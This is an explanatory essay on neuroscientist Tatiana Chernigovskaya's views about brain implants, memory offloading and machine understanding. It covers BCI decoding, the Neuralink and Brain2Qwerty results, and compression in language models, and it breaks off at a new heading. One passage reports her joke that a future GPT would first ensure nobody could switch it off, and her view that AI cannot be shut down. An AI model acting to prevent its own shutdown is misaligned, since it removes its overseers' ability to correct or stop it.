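# Tatiana Chernigovskaya on brain-computer interfaces and the merging of humans with machines

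## Who Tatiana Chernigovskaya is and what merging with machines means

Tatiana Chernigovskaya is a Russian neuroscientist and linguist who studies how the brain processes language. She directs the Institute for Cognitive Studies at St Petersburg State University. Most Russians who recognize her know her from her public lectures about the brain and the digital age. The lectures draw millions of views online, according to CNews' *Цифровая подмена* (2026), a news item about fake videos of her.

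"Merging with machines" can loosely mean relying on a phone to remember things, having electrodes implanted in the brain, or running a mind on a computer, which some people hope will one day be possible. Chernigovskaya has commented on questions close to all three, mostly in speech and often in answer to an interviewer, so working out what she thinks takes some care.

### Career

Chernigovskaya, a native of St Petersburg, earned a degree in English philology at the city's state university, specializing in experimental phonetics, the laboratory study of speech sounds. She then moved into physiology and worked at the Sechenov Institute of Evolutionary Physiology and Biochemistry until 1998, according to the university's biography of her, *Татьяна Владимировна Черниговская*. Her laboratories there dealt with bioacoustics, differences between the two halves of the human brain, and the comparative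 physiology of the senses. Her first thesis, in 1977, was about how people hear slow rises and falls in the loudness of a sound, and the same feature in speech.

Chernigovskaya defended a single doctoral dissertation, in 1993, on the evolution of linguistic and cognitive functions. (The Russian doctorate is a higher degree that comes after the candidate's.) She defended it in two specialties, linguistic theory and physiology. The author's note to Черниговская (2005), a short comment in a psychology journal, lists the same dissertation and specialties. Introductions often credit her instead with two doctorates, one in biology and one in philology; Kazan Federal University's *Tatyana Chernigovskaya* lists both.

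Sources also differ on her job title. СПбГУ's *Черниговская Татьяна Владимировна*, a university profile from about 2019, lists her as head of the Laboratory for Cognitive Studies. St Petersburg University's *Minutes of the Rector's Meeting*, which note a prize from January 2022, already call her director of the Institute, as does St Petersburg University's *When a person relies on AI to solve complex cognitive problems* (2025), an interview on the university's site. Journalists still use the older title, as in НИА Нижний Новгород's *«Нам бы надо опомниться»* (2026), a regional news agency's account of her August 2026 lecture.

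In the 2025 interview, Chernigovskaya said she had recently been studying how people process sentences whose syntax leaves it unclear who did what to whom, and how the brains of simultaneous interpreters keep up. She also works on memory, decision-making, reading and the perception of virtual reality. She said that nothing she had done "qualifies as a discovery". Her institute tracks readers' eye movements and records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. In September 2024 she told the news agency RIA Novosti that a thesis there has to present experimental results, and that a purely philosophical talk is not enough. The university translated that interview as St Petersburg University's *Tatiana Chernigovskaya* (2024).

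The university's list of her fields includes psycholinguistics, the origin of language, artificial intelligence and analytic philosophy, but not building devices that connect to the brain. She speaks about language and the brain as a specialist with more than 360 publications, but is better thought of as a well-informed scientist from a neighboring field when she discusses implants.

### How a brain-computer interface works

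A brain-computer interface, usually called a neurointerface in Russian, is a device that reads signals from the brain, sends signals into it, or does both. Родионова, Виговская and colleagues (2026), in *Материалы и технологии в нейронных интерфейсах*, a review of materials for long-term implants, define it as a set of means for exchanging information between the brain and an external device. The Moscow physiologist Alexander Kaplan, who shared a stage with Chernigovskaya in 2024, described the computer as the central part in *When we become cyborgs* (2019). It registers the brain's electrical reactions, processes them and turns them into commands. Including the user's own reaction, the process has four steps: record, decode, act and feed back.

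Take a paralyzed person who wants to move a cursor to the right. Electrodes record activity in the part of the brain that controls the hand. Suppose one of them sits beside a nerve cell that fires 10 times a second at rest and 30 times a second when the person tries to push the hand rightward. (The numbers here are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.)

The computer now has to decode that firing rate, meaning that it has to turn it into a guess about what the person intends. The simplest decoder is a straight line:

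$$v = k\,(f - f_0)$$

Here *v* is the cursor's speed to the right, *f* is the cell's current firing rate, *f*₀ is its resting rate and *k* is a constant. If the resting rate is 10 spikes per second and *k* is 0.5 centimeters per second for each extra spike per second, a rate of 30 gives 0.5 × (30 − 10) = 10 centimeters per second. At a rate of 10 the cursor stays still, and below 10 it moves left. One cell is far too noisy to steer by, so a working system adds up the rates of many cells, each with its own weight. To set the weights, the person imagines following a moving target during a calibration session, and the software picks the weights that best predict the target's motion.

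Acting is the easy step, since software only has to move the cursor at the speed the decoder gives. The person then sees where the cursor went. If it passes the target, the person tries to pull it back, which changes the firing rates, and the cycle starts again within a fraction of a second.

An uninjured body runs on the same kind of loop. The brain takes in information from the senses, sends signals to the muscles and receives information about the result. HSE University's *Neurointerfaces* explains that injury or disease can break this circuit at any link. A neurointerface carries the signal around the break, but the user also has to practice. In *Brain, augmented edition*, a magazine piece with the neurophysiologist Mikhail Lebedev, Borovikova described a user who has learned to control part of their own brain activity and can then type with it. So when HSE University's *We Are Creating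 the Medicine of the Future*, an interview with the engineer Gerwin Schalk, refers to a "direct connection", "direct" means that the signal bypasses the muscles, not that the computer has access to the person's thoughts.

Chernigovskaya made much the same distinction in the RIA Novosti interview. Asked when portable mind-reading scanners would arrive, she said they would not. She explained that she could tell from a picture of an active brain that the person was probably listening to music, but never which music. Whether or not that limit holds, it does not prevent cursor control, because the decoder needs a direction and a speed, and it can get those without identifying what the person is thinking about.

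A surgeon places invasive interfaces inside the skull, while non-invasive ones sit outside it. Electrodes on the scalp pick up the combined signal of many cells, blurred by bone and skin. Electrodes inside the skull require an operation, but they are close to the cells they record, and HSE University's *An interview about neurointerfaces with Alexey Ossadtchi has been published* describes invasive systems as highly accurate in decoding.

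### Three things people mean by merging

In its mildest sense, merging with machines means relying on outside devices, as when a person leaves remembering, navigating or calculating to something in their pocket. In *Расширенный киборг* ("The extended cyborg"), the philosopher Ekaterina Alekseeva argues that this counts as merging (Алексеева, 2024). She holds that cyborgization, the gradual joining of technical devices to the human body and mind, does not need an invasive connection. She builds on the "extended mind" of the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who held that things outside the head can be working parts of a person's thinking, and on a later book by Clark. Clark argued that people believe only a physical fusion of brain and mechanism would be a real merger because of an old prejudice that what goes on inside the skull is uniquely special.

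This argument may be too broad, because if a phone makes someone a cyborg, a notebook presumably does too. Alekseeva more or less accepts this, since writing is one of her examples of an artifact that made people what they are. She tells those who fear that technology is erasing the boundary of the human that there was probably never a firm one. Her position is consistent, but it means the word "merging" doesn't distinguish devices people can put down from devices they can't, which is the difference most people care about.

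The second meaning is implantation, in which a device goes into the head and works with a brain that still does the thinking. Public argument about it tends to shift between modest aims and enormous ones. In December 2025 the Russian state news agency carried an interview with the physicist Sergei Babin, who said that Russian scientists could develop brain chips like those of Elon Musk's company Neuralink if the law gave them a framework. The same item, ТАСС's *Академик Сергей Бабин* (2025), also reported Musk's hopes that the technology would help people control computers and would let a human become a cyborg able to stand up to artificial intelligence. Moving a cursor, as above, is an engineering problem with a visible test of success, but it is hard to say what would count as success in becoming such a cyborg.

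Another form of merging is replacement or copying, in which a machine takes over the work of the brain itself. Unlike a phone or an implant, this depends on two assumptions. A mind would have to be able to run on a different substrate (the material that carries it), such as silicon instead of nerve cells. The mind running there would also have to be the same person, not just a very good imitation. Someone could consistently accept the first assumption and reject the second.

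Distinguishing implantation, reliance and replacement shows which of them each piece of evidence is relevant to. Brain implants and memory devices involve implantation and reliance, and even impressive success with them is almost no evidence about whether a mind can be copied. Whether machines can come to understand as people do is relevant to replacement, because a machine that understood would be some evidence that understanding does not require nerve cells. It is not itself a question about merging, since it doesn't involve joining a person to a machine. Transhumanist plans to remake the human being mostly concern replacement, though they usually start from implants.

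Chernigovskaya does not always use words in these senses. In an undated talk to Moscow teachers, which St Petersburg University wrote up as *Tatiana Chernigovskaya*, she said that the world is becoming "hybrid". She went on to describe social networks, where you sometimes cannot tell whom you are talking to, although the word might suggest cyborgs.

### The record of her views

Черниговская (2020) criticized decades of science that treated the brain as a "bio-automaton", first as a stimulus-and-response machine and then as a computer, in a two-page note in a physiology journal, *Нейрофизиология в поисках смыслов* ("Neurophysiology in search of meanings"). A year later, in *Еще раз о мозге и семиозисе* ("Once more on the brain and semiosis", semiosis being the making of meaning through signs), Черниговская (2021) complained that current approaches to thought, consciousness and language, including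 attempts to model them in artificial systems, plainly underrate what is specifically human about them.

She made the same argument more strongly in a conference talk some time after October 2020, which St Petersburg University covered in *We don't have the faintest idea how reflexivity occurs in the brain*. "Our brain is not a computer," she said, citing the physicist Roger Penrose for the claim that some of what brains do is not algorithmic, so no future device could model it.

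Her emphasis had changed by April 2024, when she said in a lecture in Kazan that humanity had never before faced "a real competitor". In what she called a stupid joke, she added that if she were some future GPT, she would first make sure nobody could switch her off (St Petersburg University, *Tatiana Chernigovskaya during a lecture on AI in Kazan*, 2024). In March 2025 she told the university's interviewer, this time seriously, "We will not be able to shut AI down," and attributed her colleagues' confidence on this point to ignorance. In the same interview she recalled her shock at reading an account of her career by the Chinese model DeepSeek, which led her to conclude that such systems can analyze information as well as collect it.

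Chernigovskaya's closest comments on remaking people come from the September 2024 RIA Novosti interview. Asked whether anyone could speed up the evolution of the human brain, she said, "No, forget it," and added that people should not interfere. She called attempts to improve people through their genes extremely dangerous, because genes work in networks and nobody can remove one and know what else will go with it. Neither answer was about electrodes, so it is only an inference that she would be just as wary of implants in healthy people.

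Chernigovskaya's most recent long statement is the lecture "Cognition: who or what?", which she gave on the first day of the 11th International Conference on Cognitive Science, held in Nizhny Novgorod on August 24–28, 2026, with more than 600 researchers taking part. She began by asking how many people have ever lived, then talked about ants, octopuses, crows and a mosquito that landed on the Dalai Lama before asking who or what can be said to think. She then discussed memory that "lies in the pocket" and the difference between thinking and understanding.

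Even the talk's title is not quite certain. The agency's correspondent, who was in the hall, gave it as above. But the advance notice, НИА Нижний Новгород's *Международная конференция по когнитивной науке впервые пройдет в Нижнем Новгороде* (2026), listed a lecture called "Who is the smartest of all, or what are we to do now?", and the agency's closing report, НИА Нижний Новгород's *Более 600 участников собрала XI Международная конференция по когнитивной науке* (2026), used that title again. She may have renamed the talk or given two that day.

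Her book with the neuroscientist Konstantin Anokhin, "The Brain and Its Self" (AST), also came out in 2026. Anokhin directs the Institute for Advanced Brain Studies at Moscow State University. Svetlana Yastrebova reviewed the book in *What is my mind?* (2026) for Троицкий вариант — Наука, a newspaper produced by scientists and science journalists. The book's first part is a compact history of brain research that includes less familiar episodes, such as Napoleon's contempt for phrenology. The second part is much longer and consists of dialogues in which Chernigovskaya and Anokhin argue about what a theory of the brain would have to explain. They end by equating brain and mind. The third part collects television appearances, conference talks and articles, some joint and some by only one of them.

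Chernigovskaya and Anokhin recorded the book's dialogues in the Altai mountains several years before it came out in 2026, and the third part gathers older material, so a sentence in the book may well express a view from before the current generation of AI. Some of the views are Anokhin's rather than Chernigovskaya's, including the theory of the brain as a "hypernetwork" of neurons.

Chernigovskaya seems to have changed her mind little about the special character of human thought. In August 2026 she was still saying that AI has no real picture of the world. Her estimate of what machines can do has clearly gone up, and she also seems to have become more open to the idea of cognition outside a biological brain. In a talk after 2020 she cited Penrose's view that no device could model the brain's higher functions, while in 2026, by the agency's account, she thought cognition could probably arise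 in non-biological systems. This looks like a real shift, but in the earlier talk she was relaying Penrose's opinion, and there is also a problem with the later statement.

### Why quotations need care

The correspondent paraphrased her on this point instead of quoting her. He or she put two questions in one sentence, whether cognition requires a biological substrate and whether it could appear in non-biological systems, and then gave her opinion as "most likely, yes". Since answering yes to both would be a contradiction, she was probably answering the second. The quotation that follows supports this reading, because it is about life taking various forms and people needing more modesty when they look for it on other planets, but the paraphrase leaves some doubt.

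Official pages also contain errors. In the university's English report of the Penrose talk, she says that scientists once counted five to ten types of neuron and now count "approximately 1,000 neurons". She must have meant 1,000 types, since a few lines later the report gives the number of neurons in the brain as 85 billion.

Her remarks also lose their context, sometimes within minutes. The agency published its long account of the August lecture at 10:55 a.m. on August 26. At 11:16 it published a second story, НИА Нижний Новгород's *Татьяна Черниговская* (2026), whose headline was a single remark about people who have perfect memories and are not at all clever. That story still names the conference and links to the longer account. Later retellings tend to omit such details. RuNews24.ru's *«Не общайтесь с придурками»* (2026), whose headline has her advising readers not to associate with jerks,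 notes with approval how quickly her phrases circulate as quotations.

Some of the statements attributed to her are fake. In October 2026 the university warned that fraudsters were using AI to copy her face and voice to run accounts, advertise dubious goods and sell courses. According to CNews, the university said that these videos flatly contradict her real views. One viewer had written in to ask about a clip on the psychology of people who do not drink alcohol "according to neuroscience". A remark with a date, an occasion and a named publisher is therefore much more reliable than a striking line in a video. She has no personal pages or blogs on social networks, the university's press office said in Piter.tv's *Татьяна Черниговская предупредила о мошенниках, использующих её образ и голос*, so posts from accounts in her name are not evidence of her views.

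## Brain implants and devices that take over memory

A surgeon could implant the same electrodes to restore the use of a patient's hand, which is treatment, or to improve a healthy person's memory, attention or reasoning, which would be cognitive enhancement. The reports of Chernigovskaya's August 2026 lecture do not show whether she would judge the two differently, and in it she talked about phones and memory, not electrodes. She may well have discussed implants elsewhere, perhaps in her 2026 book with Konstantin Anokhin.

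Perhaps the closest she has come in print is a passage in her essay on free will, *Это не я — это мой мозг* ("It's not me, it's my brain") (Черниговская, 2013). She wrote that humans differ from cyborgs in having a subjective world and in being subjects at all, then added "Пока" ("For now").

She seems to have used "cyborg" here to mean a machine with no subjective world, so the remark probably isn't a warning about implants. A paralyzed man with electrodes in his head is a cyborg in the everyday sense, but he still has a subjective world. Earlier in the essay she had contrasted humans with "zombies" and other systems that lay claim to human abilities. She described such a machine again in a 2023 interview that St Petersburg University translated. A robot might sympathize with you so well that you started crying, she said, but it would still be "just good acting".

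### What the devices of 2026 restore

By 2026 at least one country had approved a brain implant of this kind for clinical use. Doctors in China restored movement in a hand that a patient had not been able to use for ten years. A chip reads signals from his brain and passes them to a robotic glove, which does the work the hand no longer can. The neurophysiologist Mikhail Lebedev discussed the case with Алешин (2026) in *Нейрофизиолог объяснил, как работают и зачем нужны мозговые импланты*. He said that others had built such implants earlier, and that the Chinese team became famous for being the first to get full permission.

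Neuralink's demonstration in October 2026 looks more like the merger people imagine. A participant in the company's VOICE trial, for people with severe speech impairments, mentally says "Hey Neuralink" and then states a task, and the AI agent Grok starts up on a computer and carries it out. The participant also dictated messages on an iPhone and made phone calls with a synthetic voice fed directly into the microphone's audio stream. Earlier, the participant had to press a button to start and stop speech decoding, but now the software detects from brain signals when the person wants to talk. Компьютерра's *Neuralink показала, как человек управляет ИИ и смартфоном с помощью сигналов мозга* (2026) describes it as an early demonstration. Engineers built and tested the new features in a 72-hour sprint.

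This implant restores a function by giving the participant a way to speak again. Grok adds abilities the participant doesn't have, but anyone who can talk to a phone can get the same ones. The electrodes would give a healthy user little more than a way to give commands silently.

Котов (2026), in *Люди с параличом испытали нейроинтерфейсы для общения голосом и текстом*, reported on three other experimental systems for people with paralysis to communicate, all presented at the Neuroscience 2026 conference. A team at the University of California, Davis had added intonation to a synthetic voice, and researchers from Georgia Tech and Emory University showed a portable system that turns brain signals into text. Another group described a person who had communicated independently for more than a year using signals linked to the intention to move. This result is less striking than an AI agent, but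 a year of unsupervised use is much closer to what a patient needs.

Work on vision is at an earlier stage. A team from the United States, Switzerland and Spain temporarily placed 96 electrodes in the visual cortex of a 27-year-old man who had lost his sight through an injury. Pulses from the electrodes bypassed his damaged optic nerve and made him see phosphenes, which are flashes of light and outlines. The electrodes don't behave like pixels on a screen, because the cortex responds nonlinearly (doubling the current doesn't necessarily double the brightness), neighboring electrodes affect each other, and the brain's state keeps changing.

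So the team trained a neural network to predict how his cortex would respond to different patterns of pulses, given its activity just before each pulse. The implant both stimulated the cortex and recorded its response, and the man described the brightness, size, shape and color of what he saw, which helped the researchers correct the algorithm. The method produced clearer images with less current, according to Internetua's *ШІ навчили керувати активністю людського мозку* (2026), a news account of the team's paper in the journal Neuron. It only partially restored sight in one person, who saw flashes rather than his surroundings.

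Elon Musk says that Neuralink's vision implant, Blindsight, is technically ready and is waiting for permission to begin trials. Стаценко (2026), in *Илон Маск анонсировал готовность нейроимпланта от Neuralink*, reported his claim that it could give sight to people blind from birth. These people have never been able to see, so strictly speaking the implant would add a function. Most people would still call it treatment, which suggests that they compare the result with what a healthy person can do, not with what the patient could do before. The philosopher Peter Singer (2017) used that standard when Musk announced Neuralink, writing that existing devices do not extend anyone's abilities beyond those of a normal healthy person.

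None of the devices above does so in 2026 either, at least for memory and intelligence. But Olson (2026) reports in *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's effort to build superintelligent AI, wants to put off having children until Neuralink or something similar can augment the children's intelligence.

In 2024, Chernigovskaya objected to improving people through their genes because the side effects are unpredictable. Her objection could, by inference, extend to electrodes. The vision study gives some reason to extend it, since the effect of each electrode depended on its neighbors and on what the brain was already doing. But the surgeons could take the electrodes out again, unlike an edited gene that a person was born with. The objection is also much weaker against treatment, because a blind patient may reasonably accept some unpredictability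 that a healthy person would have no reason to risk.

### Reading letters through the skull

Reading the brain without surgery has improved too. Researchers from Meta, PSL University and the Adolphe de Rothschild Foundation Hospital recorded the brain activity of 35 healthy volunteers as they typed short sentences they had memorized. They used scalp electrodes (electroencephalography, or EEG) and magnetoencephalography (MEG), in which sensors in a helmet pick up the very weak magnetic fields of nerve cells. A deep-learning model called Brain2Qwerty worked out the typed characters from the recordings.

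According to Internetua's *Без хірургічного втручання у мозок* (2026), a news account of the paper in Nature Neuroscience, the system got an average of 29% of characters wrong with a MEG helmet and 65% with EEG scalp electrodes. For the best participants, the MEG error rate was 18%.

Every Brain2Qwerty volunteer could already type, so the system neither restored a function nor added one. The researchers hope it will eventually help people with paralysis. But the volunteers were moving their fingers, so the recordings include the brain's control of movement. For a paralyzed user, the model would have to work from intention alone.

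The result counts against Chernigovskaya's claim that a picture of an active brain could never show which music someone was hearing. Brain2Qwerty decodes typing rather than listening, but it does recover specific content, including sentences that were not in its training data. Her claim is therefore too strong as a general rule about brain signals. Her prediction in the same 2024 interview that portable mind-reading scanners will not arrive is holding up better. MEG usually needs a bulky machine in a shielded room, while decoding from portable scalp electrodes got nearly two in three characters wrong. The volunteers were also deliberately producing text, which is very different from having a scanner pick up thoughts they meant to keep private.

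### Seventy-two slides

People already hand memory over to devices without any surgery. Psychologists use the term "cognitive offloading" for leaving a mental task one could do oneself to a device or another person. Chernigovskaya's main example in August 2026 came from the economist Alexander Auzan, dean of the economics faculty at Moscow State University. In her retelling, reported by НИА Нижний Новгород, strong students can prepare a 72-slide presentation, but when someone asks about a contradiction between slides eight and ten, they no longer remember what was on those slides. She said that when memory is in the pocket, its functions get redistributed, and asked why anyone would remember the multiplication table when a gadget calculates everything.

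The published story is third-hand, and it doesn't say how many students Auzan meant or whether they had used AI to make the slides. Forgetting slide eight out of 72 may be ordinary, and the story doesn't say how students twenty years ago would have handled the same question.

The contradiction between the two slides is more revealing. A student who had thought about both would probably have noticed it, so the students may have put material on the slides without thinking it through. If so, they had never learned the content and could not have forgotten it.

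A controlled test would not be hard to design. Researchers could randomly assign students to build the same presentation with or without an AI assistant, then question them all about it without letting them look at the file. If the assisted students did worse, the researchers could take the assistant away for a few weeks and repeat the exercise on a new topic to see whether the gap closed.

Alexander Maksimenko, a psychologist and sociologist at HSE University, reviewed less direct evidence in Коммерсантъ's *Мозг на аутсорсинге* (2026) ("The outsourced brain"). He cited Betsy Sparrow and colleagues, who in 2011 described a "Google effect", a tendency to remember where to find information instead of the information itself. Maksimenko considers this a sensible strategy, not decline. That seems right for phone numbers, but it is less reassuring for the slides, because knowing where to find slide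 eight doesn't help someone who doesn't know that it contradicts slide ten.

His best evidence on reversibility is a 2025 experiment. Castelo and colleagues blocked mobile internet for two weeks, and participants' sustained attention improved. Because the researchers changed people's internet access and measured the result, this is stronger evidence than a comparison of heavy and light phone users. But attention is different from recall, and blocking mobile internet removes news feeds and messages as well as search engines. We therefore can't tell from the improvement whether offloading in particular had done any harm, or how much.

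Maksimenko also mentioned a 2026 study that found less gray matter in part of the cingulate cortex, a region involved in controlling attention, among people who habitually use several media at once. He warned that this is a correlation, and that people whose brains were different to begin with may be more drawn to heavy use of technology. In a 2017 study by Javadi and colleagues, people who followed GPS directions had lower activity in the hippocampus, which is important for navigation and memory, than people who found their own way. Maksimenko took this as a case of "use it or lose it". The study does show that people use the hippocampus less while following GPS, but separate evidence is needed to show that their sense of direction gets worse. The hippocampus would presumably be less active while a device did the navigating even if that ability were intact.

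Vyacheslav Dubynin, another Moscow State University biologist, thinks that handing too many hard tasks to AI can weaken the brain's ability to cope with them within a few weeks. He gave this opinion in RT's *Нейробиолог Дубынин* (2026) and did not claim a new experiment. If he is right about the timing, the change sounds more like getting out of practice than like damage, and practice should undo much of it.

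Even if the students fully recovered their ability, they would still not know what was on slide eight, or anything else they had never taken in. This is probably the best argument for Chernigovskaya's particular concern about children and young people. A child who relies on a phone throughout school has less knowledge to fall back on without it than an adult who began relying on one after finishing school.

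She cannot reasonably object to memory outside the head as such, since the same objection would apply to libraries. Труфанова (2021), in *Человек и его память в цифровизирующемся мире* ("Humans and their memory in a digitalizing world"), argues that humans are distinguished mainly by a memory that members of a community can divide among themselves. On that view, storing memory on a phone continues a very old practice, and what matters is whether anyone still does the thinking.

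### Perfect memory and poor reasoning

In the same lecture Chernigovskaya warned against overvaluing memory. She said several people she knew with perfect memories "know everything but reason very poorly," according to НИА Нижний Новгород.

A few acquaintances who have excellent memories but reason poorly are enough to show that memory doesn't guarantee good reasoning, but not that it makes no difference. Testing that would require comparing many people, or the same people when they have more and less information to draw on. The examples may also be selective, since someone with a perfect memory who was also brilliant would have made a less interesting anecdote.

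Her remark was about people and AI, but applied to implants, it would imply that a chip that only added storage would leave its owner better informed but no better at thinking. Her 2013 essay supports this inference. Chernigovskaya wrote there that computer memory depends on addresses that give the location of each item, whereas human memory can reach the same item by many routes. She compared recall to wandering through a large, dimly lit house, where you stumble into the wrong room and find something you weren't looking for. This can waste time, but it can also lead to a discovery. A chip that returned exactly the record its owner requested would not produce these accidental finds.

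The contrast was stronger in 2013 than it is now, because today's language models do not look up each fact at an address and readily produce loose associations. An implant connected to one might therefore make such associations quite well. According to Троицкий вариант — Наука, Chernigovskaya asks in her book with Anokhin whether researchers should look in the brain for processes, as physicists do, or for "things", as biologists often do. This question points to a more basic difficulty, because if a memory is a process in a living network, there may be no place in the brain to put more memories.

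The neuroscientist Vsevolod Belousov, who directs an institute of neuroscience at Pirogov University, reached a similar conclusion for a different reason in an undated session on neuroethics. He said that humans take in information through senses that evolved over a very long time, so nobody is close to plugging a flash drive into the cortex and loading the Great Soviet Encyclopedia. But he expects neurotechnology to strengthen the brain's natural ways of memorizing. Chernigovskaya's objection would only partly apply to that kind of device, because the material would still pass through its owner's own perception and associations. The device would also be hard to classify as treatment or enhancement, since the same stimulator might help both a patient with failing memory and a student before an exam.

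The obvious reply to the remark about perfect memory is that people need something to reason with, as her own example of the slides shows. Auzan's students could not discuss the contradiction because they remembered neither slide. Remembering both would have made that discussion possible, though not certain.

How much an implant would help depends on what kind of memory it improved. Comparing two slides takes working memory, the small amount a person can hold in mind at once. Maksimenko told Коммерсантъ that even having a smartphone nearby reduces the working memory available, because the brain uses effort to avoid reacting to it. A device that enlarged working memory could therefore improve reasoning without storing any new facts. Extra long-term storage would be less useful if its owner had to query it, like a phone, because they wouldn't know to ask about a contradiction they hadn't noticed.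 To help with slides eight and ten, the implant would have to bring one to mind while its owner was looking at the other.

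## Whether machines can come to understand as people do

In her August 2026 lecture, Chernigovskaya argued that present AI lacks understanding, by which she meant the ability to grasp what a text means as a whole. An implant could remind its owner of slide eight at the right moment, but the owner would still have to notice that slide eight contradicts slide ten.

### The argument of the August lecture

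She started from the claim that a human being is *Homo semioticus*, a creature that deals in signs and meanings, and that "meanings outplay everything." A child of two or three can handle meanings long before it can work out syntax, according to the long account by НИА Нижний Новгород. Some meanings rest only on agreement, so people could just as well have called glasses "apple". Черниговская (2021) had already written that meaning always arises between the person who creates it and the person who receives it. She added that this usually works only when the two have comparable cultural and intellectual backgrounds.

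She then separated understanding from thinking, citing the philosopher David Chalmers. "Understanding is compression," she said, meaning that someone who understands a long text can say what it is about, which a person with a perfect memory may be unable to do. НИА Нижний Новгород, in its shorter story, reported her view that AI learns from human texts and has no real picture of the world, though good training lets it behave as if it had one. This limitation becomes apparent when a system has to apply knowledge from one field to another or relate it to the physical world.

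These remarks form an argument only with an extra premise, which neither account contains:

1. To understand a text is to compress it to what it is about.
2. Nobody can tell what a text is about without a picture of the world it describes.
3. AI has learned from texts and has no such picture.
4. So AI does not understand, however convincing its behavior.

Premise 2 is an inference. Without it, a system could compress well and still have no picture of the world. O. P. Kuznetsov, a researcher at the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow, comes close to stating the premise in his talk abstract *Проблема понимания и искусственный интеллект* ("The problem of understanding and artificial intelligence"). He defines understanding as interpretation in terms of one's picture of the world, and holds that people form that picture by acting in their environment.

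A view like Kuznetsov's would also help make sense of the phrase "real picture of the world". Earlier in the lecture, Chernigovskaya said that a hallucinated world is as solid to the person hallucinating as the ordinary world is to everyone else. She doubted that anyone can check the brain's version against an objective world, or even that an objective world exists. If she is right, a "real" picture could still mean one that someone has built by living in the world, but it can't just mean an accurate copy, because people might not have an accurate copy either.

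### What comes from Chalmers

The distinction between thinking and understanding is hard to find in Chalmers's main statements on language models. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), an address he gave in January 2023, Chalmers treats the two together and argues that neither requires senses.

Chalmers imagines a "pure thinker", a being that has never been able to sense anything. It could still judge that one plus one is two and prove that there are infinitely many primes. He concludes that such a being is possible because he finds nothing in what is known about thinking that rules it out. It would have only a partial grasp of redness or of riding a bicycle. If it could also read and write, it could think about Barack Obama, because the name would reach it through a chain of speakers leading back to the man. Chalmers uses this to rebut one argument against language models,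 but he does not claim that they understand.

In his slides for a March 2023 debate, *do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, Chalmers separated behaving as if one understands from experiencing as if one does. He thought the language models of the time might do the first without the second. When it came to whether they really understand, he answered "mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. Chernigovskaya's remark that AI behaves as if it had a picture of the world resembles his distinction, but she thinks AI lacks the picture, not an experience.

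The definition of understanding as compression is probably Chernigovskaya's, since it appears in neither the address nor the slides, and she ended her 2021 article by calling art "compressed thought". The confusion may come from the news reports, which put the sentence about compression directly after the one naming Chalmers. The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld had also defended a compression account of understanding in 2018.

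Chalmers has also been cited on the other side. In a talk on AI and the unconscious, Defays (2026) listed him among researchers who think language models may have a genuine new form of understanding. That is stronger than "mu", but Chalmers has moved in that direction. The abstract of his May 2026 lecture, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes the models people talk to as "at least quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires". Citing him therefore does little to support a flat denial that AI understands.

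### Ants, octopuses and crows

Chernigovskaya's argument does not require a mind to have nerve cells. In the same lecture, she said that cognition is not unique to humans. Ants have existed for about 200 million years, she said, and fit their cognitive niche so well that they have no need to evolve. Her colleague Zhanna Reznikova identifies "talented" individuals among them. Chernigovskaya also pointed to the octopus, whose nervous system differs fundamentally from ours, and to crows and magpies, which behave in complex ways although their brains are organized quite differently from ours.

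The correspondent's ambiguous paraphrase of what she said next, "most likely, yes", probably means that she thinks cognition could arise in non-biological systems too.

Chernigovskaya's examples of ants, octopuses and crows show that cognition does not need a brain laid out like a human one, which is some reason to expect more variety elsewhere. But these animals all have nerve cells, and no animal could show that cognition is possible without biology. Her advice to be modest about recognizing life on other planets doesn't show this either, because it also concerns living things.

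Her book with Anokhin raises another difficulty. According to Троицкий вариант — Наука, they call their system the "theory of the brain as mind" in one of the book's diagrams. This could mean that a mind is always a brain, which would make a silicon mind impossible, or only that a human mind is what a human brain does, which would allow other minds to run on other things. The second reading fits the August lecture better.

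Her two views are then compatible, because a non-biological mind may be possible even though no present AI is one. She finds that AI lacks a picture of the world, but nothing about silicon obviously prevents a machine from having one. This suggests that a machine could come to understand if it acquired such a picture, perhaps by acting in the world. Her 2026 position is therefore easier to test than Penrose's claim that no device could model the brain's higher functions.

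Her standard is still somewhat odd, because a language model can usually identify what a text is about and a crow cannot. Crows do cope with the physical world, where she thinks AI falls short. So the cognition she attributes to ants probably differs from the understanding she denies to AI, and a machine might have either without the other.

### Compression in bits

A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text (strictly, the next token, which may be part of a word). Better prediction is also better compression, in an exact sense. If the model gives probability *p* to the word that actually comes next, storing that word costs

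$$-\log_2 p \text{ bits.}$$

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A word with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, because one answer settles whether it came next. A word with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, because 1/8 is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2. The number of bits for a text is the sum of the bits for its words.

Suppose the word after "The best pet is a" is "dog". A weak model that gave "dog" a probability of 1/8 would need 3 bits to store it, and a better model that gave it 1/2 would need 1. At those rates, a thousand words would take 3,000 bits with the weak model and 1,000 with the better one. To recover the text, a second computer runs the same model, gets the same predictions and uses the stored bits to pick out the actual words. Standard training lowers the average number of bits needed per word, so training a language model to predict text also trains it to compress text.

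If understanding is compression, then language models seem to meet Chernigovskaya's criterion at least in part. The obvious reply is that this is the wrong kind of compression. Chernigovskaya meant discarding nearly everything and keeping the point, whereas this kind has to preserve every word, including the misprints. An ordinary zip program does the same job, though less well, and no one thinks it understands the text.

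Language models can also compress texts, since they write summaries. Chernigovskaya could answer that a summary is still only a shorter string of words, and that understanding what a text is about means connecting it to something outside the text. This is a fair answer, but the test is then whether the system has a picture of the world, not whether it can compress a text.

In a stronger kind of compression, though, a system shortens its own knowledge. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe an experiment in which Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on addition that wraps around at 113, as hours wrap around at 12. The network saw some of the 12,769 possible sums (113 × 113) and soon got all of those right, but it did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on the unseen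 sums rose sharply to nearly 100%.

Nanda's team had penalized large connection strengths, which favors simple solutions. They examined the network and found that it had replaced its memorized table with a rule that turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. For 55 + 71, it goes 126 steps around a circle of 113 and lands on 13, the right answer. The two philosophers count this as "principled understanding", their highest grade, because one short rule connects thousands of separate facts. It is hard to see what the network lacks under Chernigovskaya's definition, except that it can only do sums.

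### A board the network never saw

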